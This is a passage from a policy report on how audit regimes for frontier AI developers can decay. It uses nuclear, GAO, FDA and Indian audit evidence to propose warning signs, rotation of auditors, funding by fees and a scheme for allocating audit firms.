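| On time with a disclaimed opinion | 5 | 32 | 55 |
| Serious faults in those reports | 110 | 72 | 44 |
| Faults fixed within six months | 55 (50%) | 43 (60%) | 33 (75%) |

The regulator could truthfully announce that punctuality has risen from 60% to 95% and that developers are fixing a larger share of the faults. Yet the share of due audits that end in a full opinion has fallen from 55% to 40%, and the number of faults developers fixed fell from 55 in the first year to 33 in the third.

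The real loss is probably larger, because late audits can still be good. If auditors eventually gave a full opinion in 30 of the 40 late audits from the first year and 3 of the 5 from the third, the total number of audits with a full opinion fell from 85 to 43.

The drop in reported faults could mean that developers have become safer or that auditors are missing more. To find out which, a second team rechecks ten audits a year, picked at random from those with a full opinion. In the first year it finds 25 serious faults, of which the auditors had reported 20. In the third year it finds 24, of which they had reported 11. Developers have barely improved, but the auditors' detection rate has fallen from 80% to 46%.

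Tracking only the full opinions wouldn't work either. If the regulator penalised disclaimed opinions, auditors could sign full opinions on the same thin evidence, raising the number from 40 to 90 without checking anything more.

### Ten signs to count

In this table a "lead" is an auditor who can run the audit of a developer without supervision.

| Sign | What to count | Main evidence | How early it appears | How people could game it |
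|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling coverage, older backlog | Due audits that end in an opinion; age of the oldest overdue audit | Official records | Late, once staff have left | Rush the work or redefine what is due |
| Fewer qualified auditors | Leads as a share of audit staff | Official records; statistical studies | Up to a year or so before a backlog | Lower the bar, or name a lead who does little of the work |
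| Departures to auditees | Leads who join a company within a year of auditing it | Theory only | Possibly early | Hire them as consultants |
| More exemptions | Audits or tests that someone waives, postpones or rules out of scope | Field experiments | Within months | Write a narrower safety framework |
| New auditors find more than returning ones | Faults per audit, by whether the lead has audited the developer before | Statistical studies | After years of data | Change the lead but keep the team |
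| Shorter test windows | Working days of full access before the report is due | Early AI evaluations | At once | Give early access to an older model |
| More redactions and missing opinions | Requirements without a conclusion; findings that readers can't see | Official records; early algorithm audits | The same year | Give vague opinions |
| Slower correction | Days from finding to verified fix, with open findings included | Inquiries | Sometimes before a disaster | Close findings on paper or call them minor |
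| Less agreement with back-checks | Share of a second team's faults that the auditor had reported | Field experiments | As soon as someone back-checks | Warn the auditors or pick easy audits |
| Pressure on auditors | Staff who say, in an anonymous survey, that someone pressed them to soften a finding | Inquiries | About two years before the first crash, at Boeing | Let managers run the survey |

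The best-supported signs are growing exemptions, seen in two separate trials in India, and back-checks that expose false reports, as happened in Gujarat. Staff losses also have considerable support as a sign. In October 2026, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security because of staff reductions, and had lost more staff than it had recently gained, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*.

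There is much less evidence on test windows, since outsiders have been testing frontier models for only a few years. A shorter window could also mean that evaluators have better tools. The window's length belongs in the table because it is easy to record and because a developer can shorten the window without breaking any rule.

Some of these signs will be almost useless in a small regime. Suppose returning lead auditors report an average of five faults per audit and new ones report six. If faults turn up at random, the gap of one fault is clearly more than chance only when it exceeds about twice its standard error, √(11/*n*), where *n* is the number of audits in each group. That takes about 44 audits in each group. Five developers with one audit a year each would need almost 18 years to produce all 88, so regulators would have to pool results across states or countries.

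### When to worry, and who could publish

The warning levels below are judgements, because nobody has tested what levels should cause concern in AI audits. The detection rates under Gujarat's old and new systems give some sense of scale.

| Sign | Level that would justify a closer look (a judgement) | Who could publish the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and backlog | Under 90% with an opinion, or any audit a year overdue | The state, or anyone who compares its list of developers with the published reports |
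| Qualified auditors | Leads are under two-thirds of audit staff | Audit firms |
| Departures to auditees | More than one lead in ten per year | Audit firms, or researchers who use public career profiles |
| Exemptions | The share doubles in two years | Developers, if the auditor confirms the count |
| New and returning auditors | New leads report 25% more faults, over at least 80 audits | A body that can see reports by several auditors |
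| Test windows | The median falls by a quarter | Auditors |
| Redactions and missing opinions | More than a fifth of requirements or findings | Any reader, for missing opinions; auditors, for redacted findings |
| Correction | More than a quarter of serious findings open after six months | The following year's auditor |
| Back-checks | Agreement below 70% | Whoever runs the back-check |
| Pressure | More than one in five staff | An outside survey organisation |

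Most of these figures are counts and dates, so publishing them would not reveal how a model works or how to attack it. They could still embarrass a company, because with only five developers, readers may guess whose audit ended without an opinion. Publishing three-year totals would make guessing harder but would also delay any warning that the regime is failing.

Back-checks and comparisons between auditors are the hardest to publish because someone has to read the full audit reports, and Illinois officials have no express right to see them. The state could still include the figures on coverage and missing opinions in its yearly report on AI safety.

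Developers and audit firms would compile several of the other figures about themselves, which is a weakness. Federal agencies already rate the risks of their own technology projects for a public website, and in October 2026 GAO's *IT Dashboard* found that the agencies it examined had not fully considered those risks.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Complete paperwork is a poor guide to whether anyone is checking. This pattern appears in English council audits, Rajasthan's exempt days and Europe's platform audits, and it is more believable because these cases otherwise have little in common. In Rajasthan, unannounced visits revealed a collapse in attendance that the registers did not show, so when a record and a back-check disagree, the back-check deserves more weight.

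The evidence on staff turnover is mixed. The statistical studies suggest that a newcomer to a site notices more, while the FDA's records show the harm done by losing experienced people. If an AI audit firm lost half its leads, newcomers might raise the number of findings for a year even as the backlog grew, and anyone who watched only the findings would think the firm was improving.

The study of bank supervisors found no evidence that hopes of a job explained their leniency, so the data also conflict with theory about auditors leaving to work for auditees. A high rate of such departures is still worth knowing about, because each one takes a trained auditor from the regime, whatever the motive.

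A rise in findings is ambiguous too. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines what happened after congressional committees questioned agencies about improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The measured rate of these payments rose in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies had begun to look harder, and fell in later years. Treating every rise in reported faults as a warning sign would therefore penalise auditors for doing their job.

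### The High-Risk List

Spotting a failing regime is of little use if nobody fixes it. GAO has kept a High-Risk List of US government programmes since 1990. The first list had 14 areas, and the one in GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) has 38. Twenty of those 38 are listed partly because of skills gaps or too few staff.

GAO updates the list every two years. It considers whether failure in an area could cost lives, harm national security or badly impair a public service, and whether at least $1 billion is at risk. It also looks at whether the agency's own fixes are working. To get off the list, an area generally has to meet five criteria, which GAO's *High Risk List* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

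- Leadership commitment: top officials strongly support the work.
- Capacity: the agency has the people and resources to resolve the risk.
- Action plan: the agency has identified the root cause and the steps that would fix it.
- Monitoring: the agency has a programme to validate independently that the fixes work and will last.
- Demonstrated progress: the agency can show that it is carrying out the fixes and resolving the problem.

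GAO rates each of the five criteria for removal from its High-Risk List as met, partially met or not met. The National Flood Insurance Program has met all five but remains on the list because GAO thinks Congress still needs to reform it.

By 2025 GAO had removed 29 areas from its High-Risk List, after a median of six years. That median understates how long problems last, because the hard cases stay on the list. The 38 remaining areas had been there for a median of 17 years. Four of the removed areas were three censuses and the Year 2000 computer problem, which were going to end anyway. Some problems also return, as when GAO took the Postal Service off the list in 2007 and put its finances back on in 2009.

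It is hard to tell whether putting an area on GAO's high-risk list gets its problems fixed. GAO credits efforts on high-risk areas with nearly $759 billion in financial benefits over 19 years, but some of those savings might have happened without the list. In 2022 GAO examined the practices that helped areas improve or come off the list. Because it chose areas that had made progress, the review can't show how often the same practices failed elsewhere.

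GAO added food safety to its High-Risk List in 2007 and medical products in 2009, but the FDA's food and drug inspections still fell after 2019. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA missed the inspection due date at about 41% of high-risk US food facilities and 55% of the others. In the 2025 ratings, food safety fully met none of GAO's five criteria for removal from the list.

Some officials have welcomed a place on GAO's High-Risk List. Kettl (2016) reports in *Managing Risk, Improving Results* that Bob McDonald, the secretary of Veterans Affairs, encouraged GAO to list his department because he wanted to "shine light" on its work. GAO added veterans' health care in 2015, and ten years later it had still only partially met each criterion for removal. Kettl also quotes a technology expert who was pleased that GAO had listed federal IT in 2015. By 2025, federal IT was one of three areas that had regressed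 since the previous update.

Brook and Gamble (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense a High-Risk Anomaly*, interviewed more than twenty current and former officials and staff experts about the Defense Department's many years on GAO's High-Risk List. GAO and the department met regularly, but some meetings were a formality, and both sides then went back to doing things their own way. Most of the defence officials thought their programmes were inherently risky and would never all come off the list. GAO cannot order an agency to act, so it depends on Congress, but congressional committees paid more attention to GAO's individual reports than to the list.

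Even when Congress steps in, the effect seems small. Ban and Hill estimate that a programme's improper payment rate falls by about 0.17 percentage points a year after a hearing. At that pace, it would take about 26 years to bring the average rate down from its 2021 level of 5.9% to 1.5%, the level federal law treats as significant. One of their alternative methods gave imprecise results that did not indicate a substantial effect. They studied hearings, though, and being on GAO's list could work better or worse. A more direct test would compare programmes on the list with ones that GAO seriously considered but left off.

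## Design features that help audits last

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has stationed its own inspectors inside them since 1978. Few of the regimes described so far have inspected so closely for so long. Several features that may explain this record have come under pressure since 2024.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Every U.S. nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, there were about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask employees about safety concerns. Employees can also take safety allegations straight to them. Apollo's team at OpenAI doesn't have the same freedom to observe work and question employees.

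Inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from socializing with the plant's employees. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, told the commissioners how often that limit had changed. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the latest change.

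| Year | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | High mortgage rates made moving expensive, and inspectors were leaving |
| 1984 | None | GAO warned that forced moves would drive out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | To keep inspectors objective and bring in fresh eyes |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save $1.75 million |
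| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The NRC has loosened its limit on how long inspectors can stay at one site, mostly to save money or keep staff. Callan thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements. The commissioners have asked for a review of the ten-year limit, but only of its effect on recruitment and retention. The NRC could therefore judge the change a success even if inspectors who stay longer find fewer problems.

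The resident inspector programme's long life does not prove that inspectors catch most faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, even though the plant had resident inspectors.

### Who pays the nuclear inspectors

The companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates pay for most of its work. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the agency's budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover about $818.8 million in fees. Roughly three-quarters of the fees are annual charges. The rest are charges for services such as inspections and licence reviews, usually at $337 an hour.

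Congress therefore saves little by cutting the NRC's budget. But Congress still has to pass that budget, so the fees did not protect inspections from the government shutdown in autumn 2025. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported red ratings for completing routine inspections, issuing reports and giving resident inspectors experience elsewhere. NRC staff blamed the shutdown and expected all three to recover in 2026.

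Hourly fees also give plant operators a reason to want fewer inspections. The NRC bills each plant's operator for inspectors' time, so cutting 1,000 hours would save the operator $337,000.

### Pressure on the agency since 2024

GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had warned that a third of the staff could retire, and found that hiring took 148 days on average, against a federal standard of 80. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, paying 18 people a total of $335,000.

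In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It cited the plants' strong safety record as the reason. The NRC made the decision openly, after staff studied what each type of inspection found and the risk of dropping it, so the cut may be a sensible shift of effort. But the agency also changed its criteria for judging minor problems, which will reduce how many findings it records. If findings fall in 2027, nobody will know whether plants have improved unless the NRC also applies its old criteria to a sample of problems.

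Other changes move work away from inspectors. By 2028 plants will lead their own security drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commissioners also want regional inspectors trained for licensing work, as the NRC shifts its resources "from oversight to licensing". Industry fees may have led the FDA to make a similar shift.

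Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have lost protection from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said there was no cause (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). He was the first commissioner to be fired since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A few days earlier, he had voted for the ten-year limit (Hanson, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025).

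A year later the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case that the judge in the inspectors general lawsuit had been waiting for. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot bar the president from removing Federal Trade Commission members without cause. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the decision lets a president dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. Critics cited in Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026) said Trump could use the decision against the NRC.

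The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy shortly before the ruling. Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that Nieh thinks rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster. Faster licensing does not necessarily weaken inspection, and it is too early to say that the NRC has decayed. So far, the placement of inspectors in plants and the funding from industry fees have held up better than the commissioners' job security.

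### Choosing, paying and rechecking auditors

An auditor has less reason to please a client that cannot drop it. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence for not letting clients choose or pay their auditors, although it tested these changes together with back-checks and bonuses. Honest audits cost more, nearly twice as much in Gujarat, but for AI the greater difficulty is that there are so few auditors. A lottery among four firms may pick one that barely understands the developer's systems, and industry would gain a lot by capturing whoever runs the lottery. Even if software makes the draw, as it does in Gujarat, someone still decides which firms are eligible.

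Back-checks, in which a second team independently repeats some of the work, can reveal that overseers are catching fewer problems, which most administrative figures do not show. They exposed false audit reports in Gujarat and missing nurses in Rajasthan, so there is good evidence that they help where work can be repeated. But overseers may neglect back-checks when money is short. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, which costs almost nothing, but not back-checks. A law could prevent this neglect by setting a minimum share of work to recheck and funding the rechecks from the same charge that pays for the audits.

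Back-checks are less useful where auditors must use judgement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible. That would increase the share of an audit that a second firm can recheck.

### Rotation when experts are scarce

The studies of restaurants and medical device plants suggest that an inspector who keeps returning to the same site finds less. But a new inspector has to learn the site first. GAO objected to the NRC's limit in 1983 partly because inspectors took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. The table shows how much of an inspector's stay would be left after that.

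| Limit | Share of stay at full proficiency if learning takes one year | If it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 33% |
| 5 years | 80% | 60% |
| 7 years | 86% | 71% |
| 10 years | 90% | 80% |

An extension from three years to five gains much more than one from seven to ten, so the NRC's latest extension makes sense mainly as a way to fill posts.

These figures assume that inspectors stay until the limit, but many leave earlier, and a longer limit does little about that. According to Callan, in November 1997 resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1, although both could stay for five. In that fiscal year 22% of them left the programme, twice the share in 1994. Some had taken other jobs at the NRC, but the plants still lost their experience.

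Staggered rotation makes the trade-off less severe. If two lead auditors each serve four years and start two years apart, one of them always has at least two years' experience with the developer, and a newcomer arrives every two years. If both changed at once, nobody on the audit would know the company well for the first year or two. No study described here has tested staggering directly. The closest evidence is the small effect of familiarity in factory audits, where most teams had two or more people. Staggering would require twice as many leads, which a small profession may not have.

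Inspectors can also keep some distance from a site without relocating. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires inspectors at certain fuel factories to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. The same manual says inspectors should not normally return to a former posting, even after working elsewhere. That may be a mistake, because at medical device plants, an inspector's return after someone else's inspection was associated with fewer recalls.

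### Money and trained people

An audit regime will fall behind if its workload grows but its funding does not, as happened with pollution sampling in Gujarat. Charging a fee for every audit that falls due would let the budget grow with the workload. Official records show the damage when funding doesn't keep up, but they provide little evidence that fees prevent it. The FDA grew with money from fees and still inspected fewer drug factories.

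Annual fees don't reward a company for keeping inspectors out, but they can't cover a sudden rise in work. Fee caps can also leave work unfunded. The NRC is now capping some licensing fees, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected that the proposal included no funding for work above the cap. If the agency has to take that money from its other activities, inspections are an obvious candidate for cuts.

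Auditors' training has to start before the audits do. In the 1990s the NRC often sent recruits to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job. The agency had more vacancies than its training programme could fill, and it then halved the programme's staffing. If a lead auditor of frontier developers needs two years of training, somebody hired today will be ready in December 2028, eleven months after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

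Audit firms may hesitate to hire early, because federal law might remove the audit requirement and developers could hire the trainees away once they became useful. A state that wants enough auditors may therefore have to pay for the first group of trainees itself.

### Reports, deadlines and tests

A regulator that can read full reports can see whether auditors are reaching fewer conclusions or developers are hiding more. Nobody has measured how much this helps. The FAA could not act on a Boeing simulator result it had never seen, but Gujarat's regulator received audit reports for years and barely used them. A regulator therefore needs both the right to see the reports and staff who will read them. The main drawback is the risk of a leak, which reading the reports on site would reduce. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to boards and executives, but to regulators only "in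 some cases". If the law leaves those cases vague, developers will probably argue that their own case doesn't qualify.

Penalties for missed audits should be automatic, because officials who can make exceptions may keep making them, as in Rajasthan and Karnataka. But an automatic penalty can make auditors hurry. Suppose a thorough audit takes 20 weeks and the deadline allows 16. The auditor can cut a fifth of the work, sign a disclaimed opinion or be late. If only lateness costs money, she will choose one of the first two, as many English council auditors did.

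The regulator could allow a single extension, for publicly stated reasons, and treat a disclaimed opinion as a missed audit. The developer would pay the penalty if it had withheld evidence, and the audit firm would pay it if it had too few staff. This approach is untested. Extensions could also become routine, so the regulator should publish how many it grants.

Tests of AI models also need a replacement schedule, because models become too capable for old tests and learn to recognise them. Auditors might retire a third of their tests each year and run the old and new ones on the same model once, to keep the results comparable. The argument for this rests on simple theory and a few years of experience with AI models. Writing new tests requires experts, who are scarce, and a developer could fairly complain that the standard keeps changing.

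Brundage and colleagues would go further and make a finding lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a developer monitors all its internal AI agents would lapse when the developer started using one it did not monitor. This would stop companies from relying on out-of-date findings. But a developer that changes its systems every few weeks might have few valid findings left by the end of the year.

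### Protection against removal

An overseer who fears dismissal may soften a finding without being asked. The evidence that legal protection prevents this is weak, and the inspectors general lost their jobs despite having some legal protection. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can do even less to protect the heads of most federal regulators. States can presumably still protect their own officials, because the ruling concerns the president's power under the federal Constitution.

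A fixed contract that the developer cannot end would protect a private auditor, but it would also protect a careless one. A public panel could therefore have the power to dismiss the auditor, provided that it published its reasons. Sending each report to several bodies would also help, since replacing one official would then not be enough to suppress a finding.

### Proposals for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 was roughly the best practice when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2 requires more private information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant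 deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

Grading audits by level could make it easier to see when a developer sidelines its auditors. If a developer narrowed its auditors' access, its next audit might drop from level 2 to level 1, and customers would notice the lower number even if they never read the report. But an auditor who wants to be rehired could award too high a level, so somebody else has to check it.

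Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Raji and colleagues had already discussed an audit oversight board in *Outsider Oversight* in 2022.

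Pooled funding would keep any assessor from depending on a single company's goodwill. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund would pay assessors. A compulsory charge would be much safer than donations, because a company that disliked a report could stop donating.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine US audit regimes to assess who should do the auditing. The regimes covered areas such as aviation, telecommunications, financial reporting, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Government did more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They concluded that public bodies should help run the most critical model tests, especially those that examine a model's inner workings, and that private auditors could do most governance and security audits under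 public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their staffing estimate is rough and that they described how these regimes work without measuring how well they work. The second limitation matters in cases like aviation, which they classed as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, even though the FAA had left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

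| Proposal | Backlog and staff loss | Sidelining | Loss of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Little effect | Shows when access shrinks | Tells readers how deep the audit went |
| Auditor of auditors | Could delay audits if it accredits too few firms | Can challenge auditors who ignore gaps | Can recheck work and remove poor auditors |
| Pooled funding | Helps if the fund grows with the work | Little effect on a company that ignores findings | Reduces the reason to be lenient |
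| Public staff for critical tests (Stein and colleagues) | Helps if the state can recruit | Gives testers legal powers | Helps if they are skilled and independent |

### Public inspectors or private auditors

Supporters of public inspection can point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has kept inspectors in nuclear plants for decades. These inspectors have legal powers and do not compete for clients. A public body may also be a safer place for information that would help someone build a weapon.

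The NRC also illustrates the drawbacks. It hires slowly, loses staff to industry, stops much of its work when Congress fails to pass a budget, and answers to commissioners whom the president can apparently now dismiss. A private firm avoids most of these problems and can raise pay as soon as it needs an expert. But it has to please its clients, and Illinois lets those clients choose their auditor.

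Brundage and colleagues and Stein and colleagues both favour a mixture of public and private auditing, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. The main question is who should run the most sensitive tests. The argument for public staff seems stronger for these tests, because few people need to see the information involved and a mistake could do great harm. However, the state may not be able to recruit enough experts, so it could begin with a small team that repeats some of the private auditors' tests, and expand the team if it proves good at this.

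Combining public staff and private auditors works better if both sometimes check the same thing. Supervision of US banks became more lenient once state and federal examiners took turns. Having public staff test only models and private auditors examine only management would save money, but neither group would find the other's mistakes.

### Five developers and four audit firms

Suppose a state has five frontier developers, A to E, and four qualified audit firms, 1 to 4. A small public office collects the money and assigns the work. Illinois would need a new law to set this up. The amounts below are illustrative and assume a person-week of auditing costs $10,000.

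| Yearly work | Person-weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five full audits | 500 | $5.0 million |
| Ten extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents | 150 | $1.5 million |
| Back-checks of a fifth of each full audit | 100 | $1.0 million |
| Four trainees | – | $1.2 million |
| The public office and a reserve | – | $1.3 million |
| Total | 750 | $10.0 million |

This work takes about 17 full-time auditors, each working 44 weeks a year. Each developer pays a fixed $1.7 million a year plus $150,000 for each extra review, for an average total of $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. If developers released twice as many models, the office would collect another $1.5 million without having to ask the legislature for it.

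Firms serve three-year terms, but the first terms vary in length so that the developers do not all change auditors together. A firm cannot audit a company that it has recently advised, which rules out Firm 1 for A and Firm 3 for D. To keep all four firms in business, each must lead at least one audit and no more than two. Software then draws at random from the allocations that satisfy these rules. One possible result is:

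| Developer | Year 1 lead | Year 1 back-check | Year 2 lead | Year 3 lead | Year 4 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 4 | Firm 4 |
| B | Firm 1 | Firm 4 | Firm 1 | Firm 3 | Firm 3 |
| C | Firm 4 | Firm 2 | Firm 4 | Firm 4 | Firm 2 |
| D | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 2 | Firm 2 | Firm 2 |
| E | Firm 3 | Firm 1 | Firm 3 | Firm 1 | Firm 1 |

In the first year, 138 allocations are possible. In the second, only two are possible, and both assign Firm 2 to D. In the third, only one is possible. A developer could therefore often predict its next auditor. If the office let a firm spend a year on only back-checks and reviews, the third year would have three possible allocations, but that firm might lose its lead auditors. A public team that could also lead audits would increase the number of options without this risk.

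The office can redraw the back-checkers each year and announce them only after the lead firm has finished. In the table, no two firms check each other in the same year, because each might then go easy on the other. The scheme also must bar firms from taking any other work from the five developers. Otherwise a developer could hire a strict firm as a consultant just to disqualify it.

The back-checks would give a useful estimate of the share of serious faults that the whole regime catches, but not of the share that any one firm catches. If they find 20 serious faults in a year and the lead firms had reported 14 of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. After three similar years, the margin would shrink to about 12 points. Each firm would be judged on only about five faults a year, so bonuses like Gujarat's would mostly reward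 luck. A better approach would be to pay fixed fees at first and ask firms to explain the serious faults they missed.

A developer might also try to buy one of the firms, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire. Losing a firm would remove about 190 person-weeks of auditing a year, more than the ten extra reviews require in total. The trainees could replace most of that, but only if they had nearly finished their training and did not leave with the firm.
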